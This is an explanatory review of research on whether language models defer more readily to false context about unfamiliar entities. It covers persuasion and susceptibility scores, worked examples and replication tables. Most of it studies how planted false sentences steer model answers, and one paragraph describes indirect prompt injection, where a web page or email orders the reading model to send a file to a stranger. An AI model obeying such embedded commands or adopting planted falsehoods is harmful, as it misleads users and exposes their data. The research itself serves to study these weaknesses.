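# Thin knowledge as a predictor of how easily AI systems are steered

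## What does it mean for a model to know little and to follow what it reads?

A large language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When it answers a question, it draws on what it learned in training and on the text it is given, such as the user's message, a file, or a web page fetched by a search tool. These two sources sometimes disagree. One hypothesis is that the model's choice between them depends on how much it learned about the subject in training.

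*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a pair of questions. In the first, a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort and is asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The training text contains a great deal about their enmity, so one would expect that enmity to weigh heavily in the answer. In the second, the model is told that Susie hugged Alia, two invented people, and is asked how friendly they are. It has only the hug to go on. The paper presents this contrast as an expectation, not a result. It also reports a related test on a small open model, Pythia-6.9b, whose answers about famous enemies (including Harry and Voldemort) were harder to sway than its answers about famous friends. But every pair in that test was famous, so it did not test the contrast with Susie and Alia.

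A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *context* is all the text the model has when it answers, including retrieved pages, files and tool output. An *entity* is the particular person, place, organisation, product or named concept that a question is about. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers before it reads any supporting text. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Austria's official language. A model that knows the country puts most of its probability on German, and a sentence naming Tagalog may shift some of that probability to Tagalog. *Deference* means answering as the context says, whether or not the context is right.

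A *knowledge conflict* arises when the context contradicts what the model learned. Some researchers define the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) adopts an existing classification that also covers documents that contradict one another, and models whose memory gives different answers to different phrasings of the same question. The examples of Susie and Alia involve no conflict of any kind, which is why deference looks harmless there.

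### Why a model's knowledge is uneven

Text on the web mentions a few things very often and most things hardly ever. The counts roughly follow a power law, in which the item at rank *r* appears in proportion to 1/*r* raised to some power. If that power is one, the thousandth most common name appears a thousand times less often than the most common. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, a model family whose developers published their data. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. A village school or a little-cited researcher would appear far less often than Luxembourg. The *long tail* is the large number of entities that are each mentioned rarely.

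Training turns this imbalance into uneven knowledge. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, so a fact influences the weights roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, explains that rare facts produce few, erratic adjustments, and that later training on more common material tends to overwrite them.

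In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. For BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand. The count is rough. In a sample of 300 of these documents that the researchers read, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

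Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder by giving them to human annotators, who could read the background text. The annotators did best on the rare questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text), and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the original model did badly on those too. The sharp drop is good evidence that the original model could answer those questions because it had trained on the relevant documents.

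Counting only mentions of the question's entity predicted accuracy less well, and it did not predict accuracy at all for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. So a model can read a great deal about Dante and still not learn a particular fact about him. *Familiarity*, meaning how much a model learned, can refer either to an entity or to a single fact.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions. Models have grown much larger since then but are still far below that size, and researchers disagree about how much of the gap with people remains.

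*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable picture of what models know. It tests storage and recall of facts separately. The storage test gave a model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the rest. The recall test asked about the fact without that lead-in, in different phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. The difference between common and rare facts was mainly in recall. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited, a gap of 21 points. Letting the model reason before it answered cut the recall gap to 12.5 points.

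*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Li put 1,400 questions, divided into seven levels of obscurity, to 201 models. Among models with published weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and later models knew no more than earlier ones of the same size. Li argues that better training methods can fit more reasoning skill into a given number of parameters, but a fact such as a founding year has to be stored. Picking one year out of the five centuries since 1500 takes about nine bits, however good the training method. On the most obscure questions the best models reached 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses. I would not rely too heavily on that figure, since Li defined this level by what a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could not answer, which itself lowers the scores.

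*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports the bleakest numbers. It tested five open models, of 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with eight attempts per fact in each of two languages. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the attempts were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, and models from different developers largely missed the same ones. Within one family, moving from 12 to 31 billion parameters nearly doubled the share of facts known in Arabic, but at least 80% were still unknown in both languages.

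Aijaz and colleagues conclude that most of these facts are missing from the models, because the right answer almost never appeared in any of the eight attempts. But they asked plain questions, without the surrounding article that Calderon and colleagues supplied to help models recall stored facts. Aijaz and colleagues also used smaller models and more local facts, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Together, they indicate that as models have grown, fewer facts are too obscure for them, but some still are. Neither study tested whether storing a fact it cannot recall helps a model resist a false text.

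The gap also differs between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recovered 24% of the facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about prominent ones, while Llama 4 Scout recovered less than 9% at every level of popularity.

### Rare, new and private subjects

Rarity is only one way for a model to know little. Badhe and colleagues sort the long tail by language, culture, specialist field and time. The first three are sources of rarity. Some text exists in Amharic, or about the procedural rules of a lower court, but not much. A model's prior on a rare subject is usually weak but seldom blank, and the model falls back on whatever is generally likely. In Badhe and colleagues' example, a model may describe a particular person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because most people there were.

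Training data stops at some date, so it omits later events, however famous they became. A model has no specific prior for an organisation founded after that date, but it has a strong, outdated prior for a familiar subject whose facts have since changed. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of men's football, where Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final will have learned the old answer thoroughly. It is highly familiar with the entity but has no familiarity with the new fact, and it ought to follow a text that reports the result.

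Private subjects, such as a firm's internal project, a patient's file or a family's travel plans, never reached the public web, so a model would not learn about them from a larger crawl. Often only one document covers such a subject, so the model has nothing in memory and no second source to check it against.

### Filling a gap, overturning an answer, hiding an instruction

*Steering* means changing what a model says or does through text placed in its context. (Some researchers use the word for *activation interventions*, a different technique that directly changes a model's internal activations.) Text can steer a model in several ways that call for different judgements.

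Retrieval fills gaps in a model's knowledge by searching for documents and putting them into the context, so that the model can answer from them. When Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, accuracy rose at every level of rarity, and most on rare questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) sets out a plan to keep broad knowledge in the weights and use search for rare and recent facts. In its comparison on short factual questions, a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it.

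All of this depends on the model accepting what it reads, so deference alone is not a fault. A model that took nothing on trust would be useless on the subjects where people most need it to read. But a false document about Alia fills the gap as well as a true one, and the model has little knowledge of its own to check either against. Retrieval can also be less reliable for obscure subjects, as *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes search components that do worse on rare entities. For some subjects, hardly any reliable content exists to retrieve, a situation known as a *data void*.

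In the strict sense, a knowledge conflict is a case where the text a model reads overturns an answer it already had. The usual experiment puts a false sentence before a question, for instance stating that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé and colleagues note that people usually want models to follow the context, since facts change, but also want them to resist false information. Following the context is therefore right when it gives a new World Cup winner but wrong when it gives a false capital of Poland.

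An experimenter also has to check whether the model can answer correctly without the false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues did this, and the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models got none of the questions about book authors right. When such a model repeats a false author's name, it is filling a gap in its knowledge. An experimenter who skips this check will wrongly count that as the false sentence overriding something the model knew.

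Hidden instructions are a different case. In *indirect prompt injection*, a web page or an email contains a command aimed at the model that reads it, such as an order to send a file to a stranger. A command is neither true nor false, so the model can't check it against what it knows about the subject. Whether the model obeys depends on whether it treats the page as entitled to give orders. In practice, claims and commands can be hard to separate. The Austrian sentence that Nguyen and colleagues use begins with the word "Pretend", so a model that answers "Tagalog" may just be following that instruction.

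### A testable form of the hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis is that the less a model has learned about a subject, the more likely it is to answer a question about that subject with the wrong answer asserted in a text it reads. This assumes that the type of question and the wording of the text stay the same. The hypothesis concerns texts that make claims, not texts that give commands.

The claim that a model with little knowledge is more likely to follow what it reads is partly close to a tautology, since a model cannot hold on to an answer it never learned. It still needs testing, because the model could reply that it cannot confirm what the text says. A more demanding test uses only questions the model answers correctly on its own, and measures whether it abandons less familiar answers more easily when a text contradicts them.

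The effect of a subject's popularity also depends on whether the model answers before it reads the text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed models a single contradicting sentence and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates are so high that popularity could make almost no difference. When the models gave their own answers before seeing the contradiction, all five tested resisted it more when the subject was more popular. The hypothesis therefore has to specify whether the model has already given its own answer.

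Fouilhé and colleagues turned the idea into a pass-or-fail criterion for questions about capitals. A model passes if how often a country appears in ordinary text has a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with the model's tendency to keep the true capital, and if that tendency is at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models passed. The largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no correlation. Du and colleagues instead use a graded measure, the *susceptibility score*, which averages the shift in a model's answer probabilities over many contexts.

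Even if familiarity matters a great deal, researchers may not be able to measure *F* well enough to predict *D* in advance. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so researchers use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with how often entities appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of open training data. The average rank correlation was 0.76, but this figure is inflated because the sample included only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type. Among the rarest alone, the correlation was 0.10. Page views can therefore separate well-known entities from obscure ones, but they barely rank the obscure ones, where the hypothesis places most of the danger.

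A model's internal activations may be a better guide. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a *familiarity probe*, on the activations of three models. Before the model had produced a word, the probe separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89–0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probe detects whether a model can answer a question, so using it to predict *D* would require another experiment in which the same model also reads something false.

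## Do models give way more often on unfamiliar subjects?

Early work on deference was mostly about memorisation. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested whether a question-answering system uses the passage it retrieves or repeats what it learned in training. For questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, they replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with something else of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but a model that read it still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

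The researchers mainly tested T5, an open language model that they had trained further on a large question set called Natural Questions. They kept only the cases where the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then computed a *memorisation ratio*, which is the share of original answers among all the original and substitute answers the model gave after the swap. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

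The drop from 27.1% to 1.5% fits the familiarity hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Longpre and colleagues let the model see the passage when they checked that it could answer, so it could have passed without remembering the answer. In many of the unseen cases, the false passage may therefore have supplied an answer the model lacked. The ratio also leaves out answers that were neither the original nor the substitute. These were common, as the model gave the substitute in little more than half of cases at best. In a sample of 40 such answers, almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. A ratio of 1.5% therefore means that the model rarely gave the original answer, but it may still have rejected the false one.

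When a model adopted a substitute for an answer it had seen in training, it was less confident than it had been with the original passage in about 70% of cases. For unseen answers the figure was 52%, so its confidence was almost useless for detecting the swap. Longpre and colleagues also tried nonsensical swaps, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or number that the model had seen in training, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. It seldom kept original answers it had not seen, even when the substitute made no sense.

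Model size and training mattered as well as familiarity. Across versions of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorisation ratio for seen answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Training had an even larger effect. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, so that the model learned to answer from whatever passage it had, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, although the model had trained on the same questions both times.

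Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, measured familiarity more directly. They used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and counted how many of the text's 210 million documents mention each country and each capital. They then paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts like the earlier example of Poland and London.

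The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its true capital rather than the false one. Over all the prompts, Pythia-1.4b gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the true capital more often. As model size increased, this improvement appeared first for the most frequent countries and then for progressively rarer ones, as one would expect if repeated exposure makes models more likely to keep an answer. Yu and colleagues also traced part of the competition between the true and false answers to individual attention heads, components inside the model.

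Most of these prompts contradicted something the model knew. In the 31-model replication by Fouilhé and colleagues, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of capitals correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. The capitals they missed probably belong mainly to countries mentioned less often, so some of the difference among the least-mentioned countries may still come from models accepting the prompt's answer because they had none of their own.

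The two experiments disagree about whether models accept a well-known false answer more often than an obscure one. Yu and colleagues found that models adopted a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, less often than an obscure one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Longpre and colleagues found the reverse when the answers were people's names. The model accepted more popular names more often, at least where it had seen the original answer in training. One possible reason is that a model familiar with Beijing knows it is China's capital, which is evidence that it isn't Poland's, whereas a famous actor's name rules out much less. Neither paper tests this explanation. Both results show that a model's knowledge of the false answer, as well as its knowledge of the subject, can affect how often it gives way.

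### Scoring a text and an entity

Counting final answers misses smaller shifts in probability. If a false sentence lowers a model's probability for Warsaw from 95% to 55%, the model still answers "Warsaw", and the count shows no effect. Such counts also usually give one figure for a whole model or a large group of questions. Du and colleagues wanted a score for each text and each entity. They also wanted the score to work when the text agrees with what the model already believes.

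Their *persuasion score* measures how far one text *c* shifts the model's probabilities for the answers to a question *q*:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability the model gives an answer after reading the text, and p(a | q) is the baseline probability. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the text doesn't change the probabilities, and it is measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

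The *susceptibility score* belongs to a question about an entity. It is the average persuasion score over many texts, each weighted by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This average is also the *mutual information* between text and answer, meaning how much we learn about the model's answer by finding out which text it read. It equals our uncertainty about the answer before we know the text, minus the average uncertainty that remains after.

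The formal definition of the baseline is the average of the model's answers over all the texts in the set. People often describe it as the model's answer "without a context", but that answer can differ from the average, and the susceptibility score is a mutual information only when the baseline is the average.

Suppose there are two equally likely texts and two possible answers. For an unfamiliar entity, the first text moves the probabilities of the answers to 0.9 and 0.1, and the second moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each answer. The persuasion score of the first text is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. By symmetry, the second text has the same score, so the susceptibility is also 0.368 nats. For a familiar entity, the same two texts only move the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, or to 0.85 and 0.15.

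| | After text 1 | After text 2 | Average | Persuasion scores (nats) | Susceptibility (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar entity | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.368 and 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Familiar entity | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.0167 and 0.0122 | 0.0145 |

The unfamiliar entity is about 25 times as susceptible as the familiar one. The model's most likely answer about the familiar entity never changes, so counting final answers would show no effect on it, but the susceptibility score shows a small one.

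### Real and invented entities

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as *capital*, *alumni of* and *highest point*, from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same type. Among people, for example, Adele is real and Udo König is invented. They excluded invented names that appeared in the training text.

The researchers then generated 600 one-sentence contexts for each relation. A third stated an answer plainly, a third stated it emphatically (with words like "definitely"), and a third denied it ("The capital of Slovenia is not Oz"). Each question had two open forms, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and two closed, yes-or-no forms. Six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, answered the questions.

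In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open and for 61 when they were closed. Du and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so chance should account for few of these differences. The difference was especially large for official languages.

That leaves 49 relations with no significant difference on open questions and 61 on closed ones. Du and colleagues suspect that the model also knew little about the real entities in many of these relations. YAGO contains many obscure people and places, and a model may know no more about one of them than about Udo König. The researchers found some support for this on open questions, where the gap between real and invented entities tended to be larger when the real ones appeared more often in the training text. They found no significant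 trend on closed questions.

Invented names are an extreme case, so Du and colleagues also used a graded measure of familiarity. They searched about a third of the training text and counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer. Entities with higher counts tended to be less susceptible, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.23 in the same 6.9-billion-parameter model. Squaring the correlation suggests that frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. They saw a similar pattern using the number of links an entity has in the YAGO knowledge graph for the relation in question.

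The difference between real and invented entities generally grew with model size. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities to resist steering. The trend suggests that the effect does not disappear as models get larger, at least up to 12 billion parameters.

### Why familiarity sets a ceiling

In Du and colleagues' data, susceptibility ranged from very low to very high among entities that rarely appeared near their answers. Entities that often appeared near their answers also had low scores, but no high ones. Familiarity therefore seems to lower the maximum susceptibility, a pattern that the correlation of −0.23 describes poorly.

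The mathematics helps explain the maximum, because a susceptibility score cannot exceed the entropy of the average answer, a measure of how uncertain that answer is. In the worked example, the familiar entity's average of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so its score can be no higher than that. The unfamiliar entity's even split has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so its score can be more than twice as high. If a model has learned one answer so well that it gives that answer after almost any text, the average stays concentrated on that answer and the score has to be low.

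Unfamiliarity allows a high susceptibility score but does not guarantee one. If the model is evenly split between two answers after every text, its uncertainty is as high as possible and its susceptibility is zero. A model can also make a confident guess about an entity it has never encountered. It might guess from Udo König's name that he speaks German, and a sentence about someone else might do little to change that. A very small model may be bad at using the text. Du and colleagues leave open why models give way on some unfamiliar entities and not others.

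They found a similar ceiling when they compared susceptibility with a memorisation ratio for each entity, adapted from Longpre and colleagues. Entities for which the model usually kept its original answer when contradicted never had very high susceptibility scores, while those for which it seldom did had scores ranging from low to high. The group with the lowest ratios probably includes many entities whose answers the model never knew. For these, the memorisation ratio is close to zero whatever the model does, but the susceptibility score still shows whether the answer shifts a lot or hardly at all.

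High familiarity with a subject is therefore fairly good evidence that a model will stick to its answer, but low familiarity is much weaker evidence that it will defer.

### What the susceptibility score leaves out

The familiarity hypothesis concerns false statements about the subject of the question, but most of the texts behind a susceptibility score are about something else. Each entity appears in only six of the 600 contexts for its relation, so 594 of the sentences averaged into Slovenia's score are about other places, real and invented. Under the formal definition, no single persuasion score can exceed ln 600, or about 6.4 nats, when the 600 texts are equally likely. The six sentences that mention Slovenia can therefore add at most 6 × 6.4 / 600, or about 0.064 nats, to the average. That is very little on the scale Du and colleagues use to plot the scores for open questions, which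 runs to 3 nats.

A high score on an open question therefore mostly reflects how much the model's answer changes when it reads about other entities. The score is still informative, because an answer that changes after an irrelevant sentence is not firm. Du and colleagues separately found that sentences mentioning the entity were significantly more persuasive than sentences that did not, for 95–100% of the relations with open questions and 83–100% with closed ones, depending on the model. But their familiarity result directly shows only that answers about unfamiliar entities are easier to disturb. The false capitals used by Yu and colleagues are a closer test of whether a model more readily accepts a false statement about a less familiar subject.

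The score also depends on which texts go into the average. Du and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model sentences expressing gender stereotypes and then asked it about people with common first names. Susceptibility for men's names was lowest when the sentences repeated stereotypes about men and highest when they applied stereotypes about women to men. The names were the same in both cases, so a susceptibility score describes an entity together with a set of texts. Liu, Du and colleagues note in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* that the method is inefficient because a good estimate takes many texts.

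#### Truth and falsehood count alike

KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose the first answer in the worked example is true and the second is false. One text then makes the model assign 90% probability to the true answer and the other makes it assign 90% to the false one, but both texts have a persuasion score of 0.368 nats. A model could therefore have a high susceptibility score because accurate documents move it toward true answers, because false documents move it toward false ones, or both.

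The closed questions, whose correct answer was always "yes", may contain a real case of this. On these questions, entities for which the model kept its original answers through more contradictions tended to have higher susceptibility scores. If the score measured only giving way, one would expect them to have lower scores. Du and colleagues suggest that some contexts may have made the model more confident in a "yes" it was already giving.

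A text could have a high persuasion score without the model adopting its answer. Du and colleagues compared texts whose answer the model adopted with texts that left its original answer unchanged. The first group had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of the relations with open questions, but for only 34% with closed ones.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a *targeted persuasion score* to account for the direction in which a text moves a model. The researcher first chooses a target answer, such as the false one. The score is the distance between the model's probabilities and that target before the model reads the text, minus the distance afterward. In the simplest version, this equals the change in the target's probability. If the model in the worked example starts evenly split, the text that supports the falsehood scores +0.4 and the text that supports the truth scores −0.4.

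#### The limits of an average

The ceiling makes scores hard to compare across types of question. If a model puts all its probability on "yes" and "no", its susceptibility cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A question with hundreds of possible answers has a much higher limit, so a lower score on a closed question doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answer is harder to change. One remedy is to divide each score by its ceiling. In the worked example, the unfamiliar entity then scores 53% of its maximum and the familiar one 4%, so the difference remains.

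The susceptibility score can be zero even when the texts reverse a model's answer, if they all push it to the same new answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the truth before it reads anything, and every text in the set makes it 90% sure of the same falsehood. The average answer across the texts then also gives that falsehood 90% probability. No text differs from the average, so every persuasion score is zero and so is the susceptibility. Du and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using contexts with many different answers, but it would matter for anyone applying the score to a subject on which every available page repeats one false claim. A measure that starts from the model's answer to the bare question, such as the targeted score, would register the change.

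#### First words and whole answers

Du and colleagues used the first token of the model's answer as an approximation of the whole answer, because estimating the probability of every complete answer would take too much computation. This can miss a change between answers that begin alike, such as "New York" and "New Delhi", and can count a change of wording as a change of answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a *coherent persuasion score* that does not rely on the first token. They had a model answer each question ten times with the text and ten times without it, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured the divergence between the groups.

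On this measure, the effect of popularity nearly disappeared. For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, on about 2,500 facts that change over time, the correlation between the subject's popularity and persuasion was a weak 0.10, whereas the hypothesis implies a negative correlation. How often people had edited the fact in Wikidata, a public database, predicted persuasion better, with a correlation of −0.27, so the text tended to influence the model less on facts with more edits. The same model switched to the answer in the text for 78% of the facts with no recorded changes and for 61% of those that had changed. Marjanović and colleagues think that competing versions of a changeable fact in the training data make it harder for a text to get the model to adopt a new one.

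This is a problem for a simple version of the hypothesis, in which popularity alone predicts deference, but less of a problem for the claim about well-learned answers. Without a text, Llama-2 answered only about 10% of the changeable questions correctly, and most of the subjects were obscure. The experiment therefore included few facts that the model knew well, and familiarity with such facts seems to lower the ceiling. Like the original score, the coherent score also ignores direction.

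Models gave way more often on unfamiliar material in two studies that counted which answer they produced. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), six models followed false texts more often on facts they did not know or were unsure of than on facts they knew well. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models translating a sentence adopted a substitute meaning supplied in the prompt for 76% of common words and 83% of rare ones.

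## Does the pattern hold in newer models and under other conditions?

Most experiments described so far used models that are several years old and have 12 billion parameters or fewer. In 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' capitals experiment on 31 models with public weights, from GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Some of the developers keep their training text private, so the researchers estimated how familiar each country would be to the models from how often its name occurs in a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia articles and news.

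Of the 31 models, 17 met the researchers' criterion for a frequency effect, and nine of the other fourteen met one of its two conditions. The effect appeared in six of the seven Pythia models, two of the four GPT-2 models, six of the eleven Qwen3 models and, according to the paper's table, three of the nine Ministral-3 models. The paper's text, however, says that most Ministral-3 models showed the effect.

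The table shows how often six of the models gave the true capital despite the false statement.

| Model | Least frequent tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation with frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 75% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2% | 66% | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 63% | 93% | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25% | 24% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
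| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 9% | 0.07 |

The effect can be very large and appears in some newer models, but it is absent from the largest Qwen3 models.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested what each model could recall without a contradiction by giving it unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". The sentences covered capitals and five other kinds of fact, including company founders and athletes' sports. Pythia-12B completed 53% of them correctly and Qwen3-Base-14B 64%, so for about a third of the facts even Qwen3-Base-14B had no correct answer for a contradiction to displace. When a contradiction was present, the 31 models gave the true founder of a company only 7% of the time on average, compared with 58% for a country's official language, partly because many of the smaller models had never learned who the founders were.

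### Why the largest Qwen3 models are exceptions

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models trained on very large amounts of text may store even rare entities firmly, so frequency stops mattering. Alternatively, general word frequency may be a poor guide to what the training text contained.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. The Qwen3 models all reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the researchers used the same word frequencies for all of them, yet six of the smaller models show the effect. How firmly a model stores knowledge could still depend on its size, since a larger model can retain more of the same text.

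Qwen3-14B is a poor test of whether firm storage protects an answer. It gave the true capital in less than 3% of cases at every level of frequency, which left almost no room for familiarity to make a difference. The model had clearly stored the capitals, because it gave the true one 95% of the time when the researchers replaced the question with the words "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (and the same for other countries). The lack of difference between frequency levels therefore probably comes from the form of the question. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better test. It kept the true capital in 21–32% of cases across the ten frequency groups, which left room for an effect, but none appeared.

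Results for Ministral-3 Instruct 14B suggest a third possibility, that familiarity matters only up to some point. The model kept the true capital 63% of the time for the least frequent tenth of countries and 80–99% of the time for each of the other nine tenths. A correlation across all countries can miss an effect like this.

Countries are also a poor test of rare facts, because even the obscure ones appear very often in training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rarer facts, drawn from web pages that developers' quality filters usually discard. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed on 2–3% of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B on 25% and Qwen3.5-2B on 81%. A mid-sized model can therefore answer reliably about every capital and still lack many obscure facts. The leading models' low failure rates support the idea that they store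 such facts firmly, although each question had at least two acceptable answers and a model needed to give only one. Pan and colleagues gave the models no false text, so the results don't show whether a model would keep answering correctly when contradicted.

### The form of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for the capital after the same false statement. How often a model gave the true capital varied by up to 95 percentage points depending on the wording, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 80. Qwen3-14B never gave it in the question-and-answer form, but gave it 71% of the time when completing "The capital of Poland is" and 95% of the time after "Of course". The difference was only 7–16 points in GPT-2. It reached 90 points in Pythia-12B, more than the 64-point gap between the most and least frequent countries in that model.

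Testing a model with one form of question cannot show how deferential it is in general, but it can show whether the model defers more about unfamiliar countries, as long as the form doesn't push nearly all its answers to one side. Fouilhé and colleagues report the frequency effect only for the question-and-answer form, so it is unclear whether answers about the same countries would also be easy to steer under the other forms.

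Some of their variations also raise doubts about what the smallest models are doing. When the prompt denied a false claim, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-160M still preferred the named city to the true capital 97% of the time, about as often as when the prompt asserted the claim. It seems to have been repeating the name in the prompt. Pythia-12B preferred the named city in 51% of cases after the assertion and 9% after the denial, so it was at least using the meaning of the sentence.

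Changing the prompt while keeping the same countries and claims affected how often models chose the false capital. Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model choose the false capital in 85–97% of cases. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate for Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 39 percentage points for the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

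### Post-training

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually give it *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length. This might make a model more willing to accept what a user provides.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training did not consistently make models more or less likely to keep the true answer. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, Qwen3 models kept it 13 percentage points less often after post-training. The Instruct versions of Ministral-3 kept it 21 points more often, and the Reasoning versions 5 points less often. On book authors, the rate fell by about 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by about as much in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

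Two other studies report a more consistent effect. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, made models follow the context less often, and so did larger size. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models in three families rejected a short false statement much more often than their base versions did.

The test format may explain part of the disagreement. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the markers that chat models normally receive around a user's message, and read only the first ten tokens of the answer. This makes the comparison with base models fair, but people rarely use chat and reasoning models this way.

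The protection that *Rewired or Gated?* describes was narrow. When a coherent passage presented the same kind of falsehood with supporting evidence, both the base and tuned models followed it 88–100% of the time.

### Bare sentences and fluent passages

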